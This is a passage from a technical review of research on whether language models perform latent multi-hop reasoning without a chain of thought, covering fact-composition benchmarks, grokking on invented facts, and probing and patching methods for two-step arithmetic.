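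A positive value means latent reasoning, and zero or a negative value means a shortcut. In LLaMA-2 7B, the average rates in the latent group were 58% for the bridge and 38% for the answer, for a value of about 0.42. In the shortcut group they were 5% and 35%, for a value of about −1.95. The classifier agreed with the original sorting for 87.8% of the latent group and 90.3% of the shortcut group. Results for seven other models were similar.

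The 90% figure measures how well the classifier reproduces the sorting, not how well it detects latent reasoning, because nobody has an independent record of which route the model took on any of these questions. The test isn't strictly circular, since the sorting uses the model's answers and written reasoning while the classifier uses the model's hidden states, and the two could have disagreed. But Yang, Sun and colleagues designed the classifier after seeing how the two groups differed, then scored it on those same groups.

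The difference may also have a simpler explanation. The latent group contains only questions where the model knows the bridge, but the criteria for the shortcut group don't require this. If the model often doesn't know the bridge in the shortcut group, the 5% reflects missing knowledge and isn't evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

The labels are also open to doubt. Yang, Sun and colleagues use the Eiffel Tower question as their standard example of a shortcut, but Yao and colleagues' edits suggest that models usually use the country as an intermediate step on such questions.

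The best evidence for the classifier comes from a test where Yang, Sun and colleagues planted the shortcut by fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B on text that put subjects and answers together. In the latent group, the bridge's attribute rate fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's fell only from 38% to 37%. The classifier's value turns negative on these averages, as it should. This is close to a positive control, although they would still need to show that the model used the new association.

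They also report that, for the latent group, altering hidden states to weaken tokens related to the bridge lowered the probability of the right answer. The same intervention on the shortcut group would be a better test of the sorting, because it should have little effect there if the labels are right.

### Linking facts with numbers

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt instead wrote questions that use numbers to connect facts nobody would normally mention together. One three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state whose number in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its state flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly.

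Each question starts from a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an atomic number, an age at death or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies an element, a US state or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer questions also ask for a further fact, such as the state's motto or the year the award winner was born.

Greenblatt chose templates with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and applied the same rule to the intermediate values. The dataset also avoids descriptions that work almost like names. A model may read "17th US president" directly as Andrew Johnson, which would turn two hops into one. There was no search of training documents, so the protection comes from how unlikely the combinations are. (Arithmetic has shortcuts of its own, but the only arithmetic in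 these questions is adding 1900.)

The models had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 got only 3.9% on three hops, and every model was at or near chance on four. These scores, unlike latent composability, include questions where the model may be unable to recall one of the facts. That probably matters little for recent models, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, but it could explain some of GPT-4's failures.

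Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its response and marked any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. Its scores would be too high if the service sometimes hid the reasoning, but Greenblatt puts the chance of a significant overestimate at a bit under 10%. The model's near-chance score on four-hop questions is reassuring, because hidden reasoning should have made them easy.

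The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at remembering award winners. Many questions in the main set, like most SOCRATES questions, require finding an award winner from a year. Greenblatt doesn't give separate scores for these questions, but Gemini's 60% overall suggests that years are much less of an obstacle for newer models than the SOCRATES results imply.

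Scores for later models come from other datasets. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on chains of Wikidata facts. They turned reasoning off and used only chains where the model knew every fact. The models got 37% to 64% of two-hop questions right, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts, using invented names, every model scored 100% on two-hop questions. So these models can follow a two-step chain, but often fail when they have to recall the facts.

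Detkov and colleagues filtered less strictly than SOCRATES. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two of its entities that weren't neighbours, or if one entity's name appeared in the name of an earlier one. Their example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", would probably pass, even though biographies of Steven Spielberg mention both *Jaws* and 1946. GPT-6 Astra's results, described above, come from only 24 prompts and aren't comparable with results on either dataset.

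### What a right answer says about the middle step

If a model gets many questions like the Pushkin one right, it probably isn't guessing or relying on direct association. Its answers depend on Pushkin's age at death, so something inside the model must carry information that distinguishes 37 from other ages. Accuracy doesn't show what form that information takes, where it is, or whether a probe would decode it as the number 37. In the Cambodian case, accuracy doesn't show that the model used the expected intermediate at all.

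A wrong answer is also poor evidence that the intermediate is missing. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died, and it was right 128 times out of 128. When asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, it was wrong every time. On larger sets of such questions, it scored 85.7% when the sum was the answer and 7.3% when it had to convert the sum into an element. The model can evidently compute such sums, so when it fails to name the element, it may not have computed the sum, or it may have computed the sum but been unable to use it.

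Accuracy can also rise without any change in how the model handles the middle step. Shi shows this with models fine-tuned on new facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. Models given ordinary fine-tuning answer 81% to 89% of test questions correctly when the final answer is Japan, the word they were trained to produce. Accuracy is about 30% when Japan is the bridge, as in a question asking for the head of state of that person's country. Questions where the new fact supplies the final answer make up 241 of the 300 test cases for Qwen2.5-7B, so its overall score of 71% is a poor measure of whether it can use a new fact as an intermediate step.

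To test whether a model uses 37 on the Pushkin question, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by replacing the relevant hidden state with one from another question. Rubidium has atomic number 37, and strontium has 38. If the model relies on the number, a hidden state from a question about rubidium should leave the answer as goldenrod, while one from a question about strontium should change it to the columbine, the flower of Colorado, the 38th state.

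## Models trained on invented facts

SOCRATES and similar filters guard against training text that the researcher cannot see. A researcher can instead invent facts and teach them to a model. If Russ, his wife Hay and her birthplace, Showing, exist only in data the researcher wrote, the researcher knows every sentence that could link Russ to Showing. This also rules out detours like the one through Phnom Penh, because the model has read nothing else about Hay. However, the model may not store invented facts the way it stores John Lennon's marriage to Yoko Ono.

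### A late jump in accuracy

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small models from scratch on a made-up world of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations linking it to other entities at random, giving 40,000 single facts. A two-hop question was an entity followed by two relations, like "Barack, wife, born in", and the model had to produce the next token, "1964".

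The training data contained every fact, but the researchers kept 5% of them out of the two-hop training questions. They built about 274,000 two-hop questions, or 7.2 per fact, from the other 95%. They then tested the model on new combinations of facts it had seen in two-hop questions and on combinations of the reserved 5%.

The eight-layer model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then it had never got more than 9.2% of the new combinations right. The researchers kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps its accuracy on the new combinations was almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The model's accuracy on the reserved facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

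Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. Memorising everything requires about 314,000 entries, while looking up one fact and then another requires at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. The model memorises first, but training penalises large weights, which eventually favours the solution that stores less. In line with this, a stronger penalty sped up the change, as did more two-hop questions per fact.

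The researchers found the circuit by patching in states from questions that differed by one token and counting how often the answer changed. In the finished model, layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and store the bridge entity at the first relation's token ("wife"). The layers above combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

This also explains the failure on reserved facts. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact that serves as a second hop, and nothing in training made the model store the reserved facts there. The bridge entity still formed at layer 5 on these questions. When Wang and colleagues made the lower four and upper four layers share weights, so that one copy could serve both hops, the model slowly learned to answer these questions.

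In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the two positions separately. Their model eventually learned to use a reserved fact as the first hop, but never as the second. It also failed to use an ordinary fact as the second hop when all training questions with the fact in that position were removed, even if the fact still appeared on its own and as a first hop.

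### Readable before it is used

In Wang and colleagues' model, the logit lens could recover the bridge entity at layer 5 even while the model was apparently still answering from memory. At that stage, patching the state had little effect on the answer. Ye and colleagues found that the logit lens recovered the bridge entity from 92.1% of the relevant states during the memorising stage and from 98.8% once the model could answer new combinations.

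"Barack, wife" is both the start of a two-hop question and a complete one-hop question whose answer is Michelle. Later tokens can't affect earlier states, so the state at "wife" is the same in both questions. Training on the single fact that Barack's wife is Michelle is enough to make Michelle readable there. With questions written in this order, a successful readout at that token is therefore no evidence of two-hop reasoning.

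### Teaching invented facts to pretrained models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models already trained on English text. They invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. For 450 of them, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and they tested the models on the two-hop questions. They wrote each question and answer in 30 ways.

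They then made the task easier in several ways.

| Where the model got the two facts | Models | Two-hop accuracy without a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, learned from separate documents | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | chance |
| Both invented, learned from the same document | Llama 3 8B | above chance |
| Both invented, stated in the prompt among 10 other chains | Llama 3 8B | above chance |
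| First fact invented, second known from pretraining | Llama 3 8B | about 20% |

Models trained on the facts in separate documents recalled each fact and did well when they could write out the steps, but failed completely when they could not. Without the steps, the two open models assigned the right city no more probability than a city taken from a different question.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans tried two remedies. One was to train the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher layers, in case the facts had been stored in the wrong order. This didn't help. Wrong order was unlikely to be the whole problem, since facts spread evenly over the layers would be in the right order about half the time.

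The other remedy rewarded the model during training for having the bridge entity readable at layer 10. The entity became readable there on the training questions but mostly not on the test questions, so this experiment doesn't rule out that having the bridge entity is enough.

The result for facts in the same document is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. If Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, the model can learn to go straight from Russ to Showing, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. When they put facts about three other chains between the two facts, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other chains, it fell to chance. A model that had learned only which names appear in the same document would also beat chance with three other chains, because it would be guessing among only four cities.

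The mixed condition, which combines an invented fact with a natural one, is the most informative. In one of 17 datasets, the model learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of Nadia's favourite language. It knew the invented facts almost perfectly and about 65% of the natural ones, so 20% accuracy on the two-step questions is roughly a third of what it could have achieved. Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts cannot produce this result. That holds for programming languages, but I would want a check for the dataset on countries of birth. Their example there pairs the same name with Finland, which the model might guess because Virtanen is a common Finnish surname.

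They take the results to mean that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, and that both failures and successes depend heavily on the experimental setup. They leave open why one natural fact makes such a difference. Results from the small models suggest an answer. In the fully invented condition, the test facts had never appeared in a two-hop question, like the facts Wang and colleagues reserved. In the mixed condition, the second hop is a fact like who created Scala, which has plausibly appeared as a second hop many times in pretraining text. The new fact is in the first hop, where Ye and colleagues' model could handle it.

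If this is right, the models should fail when the arrangement is reversed. Shi's fine-tuned models, described above, are a partial test of this prediction. They did much better when the new fact came second than when it supplied the bridge, which contradicts the prediction unless the models were just producing the word they had been trained to produce.

### Longer chains, one hop at a time

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on profiles of 500 invented people ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and on questions of up to four hops, such as the two-hop "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The people formed five tiers of 100, and each of the 20 relations linked people in one tier to people in the next.

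They trained a separate probe for each hop. On four-hop questions, only the last token before the answer held all four entities, so they intervened there. Suppose a question runs through Robert, William, Emma and Liam. To test the second hop, they would find another question that runs through Robert, Adam, Emma and Liam, insert its state at one layer, and measure how far the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first entity mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the later ones mattered in higher layers.

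The effect fades in higher layers, where a state from the question that went through Adam works about as well as the original, because the model has reached Emma on both questions by then. The state seems to encode Emma but not how the model got there.

The swap is less selective than it sounds. Robert can lead to both William and Adam only through different relations, so the inserted state also comes from a question with a different second relation. Inserting a state that held only a copy of that relation could produce the same drop. The probes show that the entities are present at this position, but they can't show whether the model was using the entities or the relation.

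The amount of training data needed rises steeply with the number of hops:

| Hops | Training questions that gave over 80% accuracy | Next smaller amount tested | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | none | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 100,000 (4.9% accuracy) | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 (6.3% accuracy) | 12.5% |

Yao, Du and colleagues call this growth exponential. That claim rests on two steps, and the two-hop figure may be too high because they tested no smaller value. The number of possible questions grows even faster, by a factor of 20 per hop, so the share of them that the model needs to see shrinks as hops are added.

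The task seems to require so many training questions because of the number of relation combinations. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Teaching the model shorter chains first also helped a lot. It then needed 100,000 four-hop questions, on top of 132,000 shorter ones.

They also prove that, if attention does not depend on the starting person, some sets of relations require

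L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of numerical precision, d the width of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. For a GPT-2 of this size at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound says nothing useful about four hops. Their experiments are better evidence that depth matters. On a smaller dataset, two layers gave 31% on two-hop questions and three gave 96%, while four-hop questions took five layers to reach 95%.

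### Whether the bridge entity has one representation

A probe gives the same label to every state that stands for Michelle. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Wang and colleagues' design to test whether the model also treats those states as the same. In that design, about 20 different facts lead to each entity. For example, Michelle might be the answer to both "Barack, wife" and "Malia, mother".

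The researchers took a two-hop training question, "Barack, wife, born in", and replaced the layer-5 state at "wife" with the state from "Malia, mother". If the two states are interchangeable, the answer should still be 1964. They also replaced the state at the second relation, "born in", with a state from a question with a different answer, so that the model could not read off an answer it had already computed there.

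As a positive control, they inserted random noise in the same place. Accuracy dropped, so the model was not simply ignoring the state.

Early in training, the replacement usually failed. Its success rate with states from ordinary facts rose at the same time as accuracy on new combinations. Its success rate with states from reserved facts rose later, together with accuracy on questions whose first hop was a reserved fact. So while the model was memorising, its state for Michelle depended on which fact had led to her, and these states became interchangeable only later.

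Zhang and colleagues conclude that this alignment drives generalisation. The timing is consistent with their conclusion, but it doesn't show that alignment is enough for generalisation. In Ye and colleagues' larger models and three-hop tasks, states for the same entity became similar early, while accuracy rose only gradually.

Ye and colleagues also made the opposite swap. They inserted the state for one bridge entity into a question about another and counted the swap as a success only if the model gave the exact answer that the new entity implied. For example, if Michelle's state goes into a question about the birth year of someone else's father, the model should answer 1964. The swap worked mainly in the middle layers at the first relation's token, and hardly ever during memorisation. This test is more demanding than noise, which can spoil an answer in many ways.

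Even the fully trained model represents Michelle differently when she is a bridge entity than when she is the subject of a question. Zhang and colleagues compared her layer-5 state as a bridge with her layer-1 state as a subject. The cosine similarity for such pairs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, averaged −0.003, compared with 0.81 in a looped version of the model. A probe trained on entities that appear as subjects could therefore miss the same entities when they are bridges.

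Balesni and colleagues had speculated about this kind of mismatch, in which training shapes the bridge entity as an output but the second hop needs it as an input. A similarity near zero doesn't prove that the upper layers can't use the state, but two other results support the idea. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially when Zhang and colleagues trained the layers above layer 5 to look up reserved facts from layer-5 states. The looped model answered 97% of questions with a reserved second hop and 84% of those with two reserved facts, while the standard model answered almost none.

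### How far the results carry over

The mechanism has some support beyond experiments with made-up tokens. Zhang and colleagues' looped GPT-style model correctly answered 79% of questions with a reserved second hop when the facts were sentences drawn from Wikidata. Yao, Du and colleagues repeated their experiment with a GPT-2 already pretrained on ordinary text, and it needed the same tenfold and hundredfold increases in data on the larger dataset.

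*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* comes closer to ordinary pretraining by training models on English biographies of 100,000 invented people. Two-hop accuracy reached 76% for people who appeared in two-hop text, but stayed at 1% to 2% for people who appeared only in single facts, under all nine ways of adding two-hop text about others. The 76% may be mostly recall, since the model had read combined facts about those same people, and the authors suspect that it learned associations specific to each person. The models had at most 774 million parameters, and the paper leaves open whether related facts that occur together in long natural documents could have the same effect as the two-hop text.

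The training objective may also matter. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies train models to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. A standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost no questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example. Their looped design, which passes the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary token, was almost perfect on these questions in two of three versions when trained on answers alone. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined because of errors in the second hop, although the model still recalled both facts.

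This suggests that looping alone may not be enough when an entity has never served as a bridge before. Next-token training can still produce two-hop reasoning. Yao, Du and colleagues also trained on every token, and their models succeeded, though on questions whose bridge entities had appeared in other two-hop examples.

Failures in small models are a poor guide to what large ones can do. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did badly on two-hop questions even when the prompt stated all the facts in seven short sentences. The best model got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The much stronger open models that Detkov and colleagues tested easily answered questions of this kind.

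The rule that a model can use a fact as a second hop only if the fact served as one in training is harder to test on large models. Gemini 3 Pro's success on Greenblatt's odd combinations doesn't refute the rule, because a fact like "element 86 is radon" probably appeared as a second hop elsewhere in the pretraining text. A direct test would be to teach a large pretrained model invented facts and vary only whether each one appears as the second hop of a training question.

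## Two-step arithmetic, where a probe can mistake a copied digit for a result

With arithmetic, the difficulty comes more from the inputs than from what a model has learned. The prompt contains the digits that determine the intermediate result, and the model carries traces of them to later positions, so a probe that outputs 5 may be inferring it from the 2 and the 3 rather than detecting a sum the model has computed.

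### Probing a chain of thought as the model writes it

Kudo and colleagues wanted to know whether a model already has its answer before it starts a chain of thought, in which case the written steps would not have produced the answer. Their problems come in five levels. The easiest is a = 1 + b, b = 2, and the hardest takes three additions: a = 1 + b, b = 2 + c, c = 1 + 2. The model sees three worked examples and then writes its steps in their style. For a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3, it copies both equations, writes b = 5, substitutes the 5 into the first equation and ends with a = 6.

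As noted earlier, the best probes on Qwen2.5-7B reach only 50.5% accuracy for b and 17.9% for a before the chain. Inside the chain, they decode every value needed for the answer with 95% to 100% accuracy at all five levels. The needed values that require any calculation pass the 90% threshold only inside the chain. The only value to pass it earlier is b = 2 in the easiest problems, which the model just has to copy.

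They then used activation patching. They divided the states into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers, replaced one block at a time with states from another problem, and counted how often the output changed to the other problem's value. Replacing states in the chain often changed the final answer, while replacing states in the question had little effect. The 5 in "a = 1 + 5" depended on the "b = 5" just before it and hardly at all on the "b = 2 + 3" before that, so the model seems to look up the result it has written instead of adding again. Kudo and colleagues think this supports their conclusion from the probes, and add that the chain is a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

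The patching supports half of this claim. The researchers kept the text of the chain fixed during each patched run, so the original "b = 2 + 3" was still available to the model. Under those conditions, the answer clearly goes through the text. But if a 5 had already formed while the model processed the question, the model would not have had to use it, and replacing it would have changed nothing. The evidence that no early 5 exists therefore comes from the probes, and their 50.5% result is a weak basis for that conclusion.

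They also had Qwen2.5-7B answer without a chain of thought. It solved 77.8% of the problems, and the best probes at positions before the answer read b with 69.1% accuracy and a with 40.8%. Because neither accuracy passed 90% at any position, they suggest that when a model fails to solve a problem, it probably doesn't represent the intermediate value. The 90% threshold can't support that conclusion. A probe trained to output the correct value may fall short of 90% simply because the model gets 22% of the problems wrong, and average accuracy doesn't show whether the probe fails on those same problems.

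### A digit that is present and hard to read

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, by the independent researcher Aur Shalev Merin, retests these results. It starts with a simpler test of whether a probe at the end of a prompt can find a digit that the model only has to copy. In ordinary maths word problems, the probe read the digit perfectly on the digit's own token but was at chance from three tokens later through the end of the prompt. Either the digit had not reached the later positions, or the probe missed it.

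To find out which, Shalev Merin used minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token. The 77 questions yielded 137 families of ten prompts, identical except for the last digit of one number, which ran from 0 to 9. Any difference between the final states in a family must therefore come from that digit. Shalev Merin subtracted the family's average from each state, trained a probe on what remained, and tested it on questions not used in training.

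At the last prompt token, this probe read the digit with an accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 on average in three models, and 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth. Chance is 0.10. A standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reached 0.12 to 0.27 in the same models.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a 7 adds 2 units along some direction in the hidden state and an 8 adds 3, while the rest of the question contributes anything from 0 to 20. A reading of 14 could come from a 7 in a question that contributes 12, or from an 8 in a question that contributes 11. A standard probe can't separate these cases, but subtracting the family's average removes the question's contribution and leaves the digit's contribution. In Ouro-1.4B, the fourth model, the spread within a family was 5% to 7% as large as the spread between questions.

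More training data improved the standard probe but didn't close the gap. After 45,249 training questions, it reached 0.52 at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.31 in Ouro-2.6B. The curves had not completely flattened, so these results don't rule out a probe that could close it. The minimal-pair probe needs other versions of the same question, so it isn't a better tool for everyday use. It shows only that the digit is present.

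So a failed probe is weak evidence that the intermediate result is absent. The same experiment also weakens the evidence from successful probes. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a park and, using minimal pairs, could recover the number or colour of the benches almost perfectly at the last prompt token of Ouro-1.4B. If irrelevant details are recoverable there, the digits of the problem will be too, so a probe for their sum may be using those digits rather than a sum the model has computed.

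The first problem still affects Kudo and colleagues' prompts, but less, because they all share one format and differ in little besides letters, digits and signs. In a rerun of their set-up, Shalev Merin found that a standard probe for the first digit of b's equation scored 0.59 at the last prompt token, while minimal pairs gave 1.00 there. Under the 90% rule, the standard probe's score would count that digit as missing, although it is certainly present.

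### What control tasks catch

The worry that a probe may do the work itself is not new. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. A probe can learn random tags only by memorising which word has which tag, so they proposed judging probes by their selectivity:

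selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random tags with 71.2%, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

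The method depends on choosing a control that matches the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states at different positions in a chain of thought, where a probe can score well just by recognising the position. Its control tasks therefore give all states at a position the same random label, or shuffle the real labels within each position. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the more basic assumption that hidden states can't themselves help with a random task. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which should mean the probe is unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

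Control tasks don't catch a probe that finds copies of the 2 and the 3 and adds them itself, because such a probe has memorised nothing and will work on sums that weren't in its training data. Kudo and colleagues used different expressions in their training and test problems, which guards against memorisation but doesn't rule out a probe that adds copied digits.

### Four tests for a computed value

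**Copies.** It may seem that a linear probe can't add two digits if the state holds only a separate code for each. It can. For digits x and y, its total for each candidate value s can be

total(s) = 2s·x + 2s·y − s²

Each term involves at most one of the digits, so separate codes are enough to calculate it. For 2 + 3, the totals for the candidates 4, 5 and 6 are 24, 25 and 24, and the probe outputs 5. This works for every pair, because the total equals (x + y)² − (x + y − s)², which is highest when s is the sum. The probe reads every sum correctly from states in which no addition has taken place. (Kudo and colleagues' problems mix plus and minus signs, so this exact recipe would fail on them, but a probe could still beat chance.)

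Shalev Merin measures how accurate a probe can be using only copied digits by training it on artificial inputs that contain only a separate code for each digit. Its accuracy on these inputs is the copy ceiling, which a probe on the model's real states has to beat. The ceiling depends on what the probe is trained to predict. The recipe above relies on sums that keep growing, so it fails for the last digit of a sum, which returns to 0 after 9. If all pairs of final digits are equally common, the copy ceiling for the last digit is 0.10, no better than guessing.

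A probe that beats the copy ceiling shows that the model has combined the digits somehow, but not that it has added them. When Ouro-1.4B read plain additions, a probe just before the answer beat the ceiling by 0.37 for the sum and by 0.46 for the difference, even though the model had not been asked for the difference. Neural networks mix their inputs in many ways, and a probe can read several combinations from the same mixture.

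The second test therefore swaps the operation. In one version of a story, a friend gives Maya more stickers, and in the other the friend takes some away. If the model computes the first step, the sum should stand out in the first version and the difference in the second. Shalev Merin removes the copies from the states and measures what share of the remaining variance each combination explains. With D₊ as the sum's share minus the difference's share on plus problems, and D₋ as the reverse on minus problems,

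I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A model that always favours differences raises D₋ and lowers D₊ by the same amount, so a fixed preference cancels out in their average, I. In Ouro-1.4B, at a position discussed below, the sum explained 0.006 and the difference 0.004 on plus problems, so D₊ is 0.002. On minus problems, the sum explained 0.001 and the difference 0.008, so D₋ is 0.007 and I is 0.0045. The combination each problem needed explained 0.007 on average, and I is about 0.64 of that (0.63 when calculated from the unrounded values).

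Whether a ratio of 0.63 is high depends on what mixing the digits alone would produce. Shalev Merin built 420 sets of synthetic states that contained copies of the digits and some generic mixture of them, but no computed step. The highest ratio in any set was 0.19. The threshold is 1.5 times that, rounded up to 0.30.

The evidence so far concerns what the states contain, not whether the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes read a linguistic property about equally well whether or not the model's task required it. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), Elazar and colleagues addressed this problem by removing the direction a probe had found and measuring how the model's performance changed.

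The fourth test, which Shalev Merin calls a clamp, replaces part of the model's state instead of removing it. It finds the directions in which the states for different values of the intermediate differ, removes any overlap with the copied digits, and sets the state along what remains to the value from a partner problem. If the model uses the intermediate, its output should change to match. This has to happen at least 10 percentage points more often than with the same replacement along random directions. On Kudo and colleagues' problems in a shortened chain format, a clamp that kept the overlap with the copied digits changed the b that the model wrote in 30% of pairs, compared with 2% for a clamp that removed it.

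### Trying the tests where the answer is known

Each test could fail because of its own flaws, so Shalev Merin ran positive controls. The first version of the operation swap, which compared the accuracy of probes for the sum and the difference, failed its control. It missed b one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote b in a chain, where the model must have had the value. At that point probes could read even random functions of the two digits with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, so the correct function could not score noticeably higher.

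The replacement, the version based on variance, passed two new controls, in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It gave no false positives in 420 new synthetic sets, but gave one in a later batch of 270. A control in a smaller Qwen model could not count because the model was right only 78% of the time and the rule required 80%. Shalev Merin chose Mistral as a substitute after seeing the other results, though the statistic was already fixed. Three tokens before the model wrote b, the variance-based version gave an unclear result, so an unclear result elsewhere does not mean that a value is absent.

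The first two controls were easy for the clamp. It changed the written b in 61% of pairs when applied one token earlier, where the value is the next word the model will produce. When applied to the written b itself, where the value is already in the text, it changed the a that followed four tokens later in 81% of pairs.

The third control used a value the model never writes. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of a given city's country. When Shalev Merin replaced the whole state at the city's last token with one from a city in another country, the answer changed to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts, so the model uses the country information at that token. The clamp, which changed only the country's directions, had the same effect in 79% of 1,038 pairs. Changing the directions for the city's name had no effect.

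The country was even easier to read at the last token of the question, where a simple readout identified it with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on. But up to layer 20, replacing the whole state at that token left the answer almost unchanged. Someone relying on the readout alone would have wrongly concluded that the last token was where the model had the bridge entity ready for the second hop.

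This is the clearest case in this literature of a probe finding a known intermediate at a position where the model doesn't use it. The test replaced the entire state, so the researcher can't have missed the right direction. The result seems to conflict with *CaKE*, where Yao and colleagues changed the same model's answers by replacing the country at the last token. The two experiments used different questions and inserted different things, and they may have acted at different layers.

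A last control used five small networks trained to use an unwritten value eight tokens after it formed. Distributed alignment search, described in the section on small networks, had located the value, and the clamp detected it in all five. The operation swap also gave positive results in these networks, but it did so even at positions where the value was readable and unused, so it shows only that the value is present. The clamp detected the value in only three of the five networks when removing the copies also removed most of the value's own directions, leaving 26% to 44% of them.

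An intervention can therefore produce a null result because the method is flawed. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) addresses this problem by training probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answers. Since a working direction exists, the probe is at fault if its direction doesn't change the answers.

### Retesting the claim about chains of thought

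In Qwen2.5-7B, Shalev Merin first reproduced the original probe results at a somewhat higher level, with 0.64 for b and 0.32 for a before the chain. The operation swap gave unclear results at every position, even though the digits of b's equation were combined well beyond the copy ceiling. Much of the earlier work would have taken that combination as a sign that b was computed early.

When the model writes a chain, the tests can't show whether it has computed b beforehand. In the original format, replacing the whole state at the end of b's equation never changed the b that the model wrote, but this was an informal check on 40 pairs, and the model copies the equation out again anyway. In a shorter format that goes straight to "b = 5", the same replacement changed the written b in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the directions for the copied digit also changed it in 96%. The model evidently uses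 the copied digit from that position to write the chain, though the position may also hold other information.

The results are firmer when the model answers directly, which it did correctly on 69% of random problems. Here Shalev Merin replaced whole states, which avoids the clamp's weakness. Take these two problems:

- a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, where b is 5 and a is 6
- a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, where b is 4 and a is 6

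Five tokens separate b's equation from the answer: the semicolon, the question's letter and question mark, and the letter and equals sign that begin the answer line. Suppose these positions carry the value of b forward. If the researcher inserts the second problem's states there while the model works on the first, the model should add the first problem's 1 to the second problem's 4 and answer 5, which is not the answer to either problem.

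Since both problems have the answer 6, this design can't detect whether a finished answer is being carried forward. To test for that, a second set of pairs keeps the first equation the same so that the answers differ. If the second problem is a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 1, the output should change from 6 to 5 whether b or the answer is carried forward.

| States replaced, at every layer | Digit that differs in b's equation | Equal answers: share of pairs with the predicted answer | Different answers: share of pairs with the partner's answer |
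|---|---|---|---|
| The five positions after b's equation | first | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| The five positions after b's equation | second | 0.2% | 8.3% |
| The token of the digit that differs | first | 90% | 99.8% |
| The token of the digit that differs | second | 88% | 99.9% |

The model does not carry b forward as a separate value past b's equation. It goes back to the digits late, since their tokens stop mattering only after layer 23 of 28. This agrees with Kudo and colleagues about the intermediate value, and is much stronger evidence than a probe's failure to reach a threshold. At the last token of the question, a probe read b with an accuracy of up to 0.58, against 0.20 for always guessing the most common value, but replacing the whole state there had no effect.

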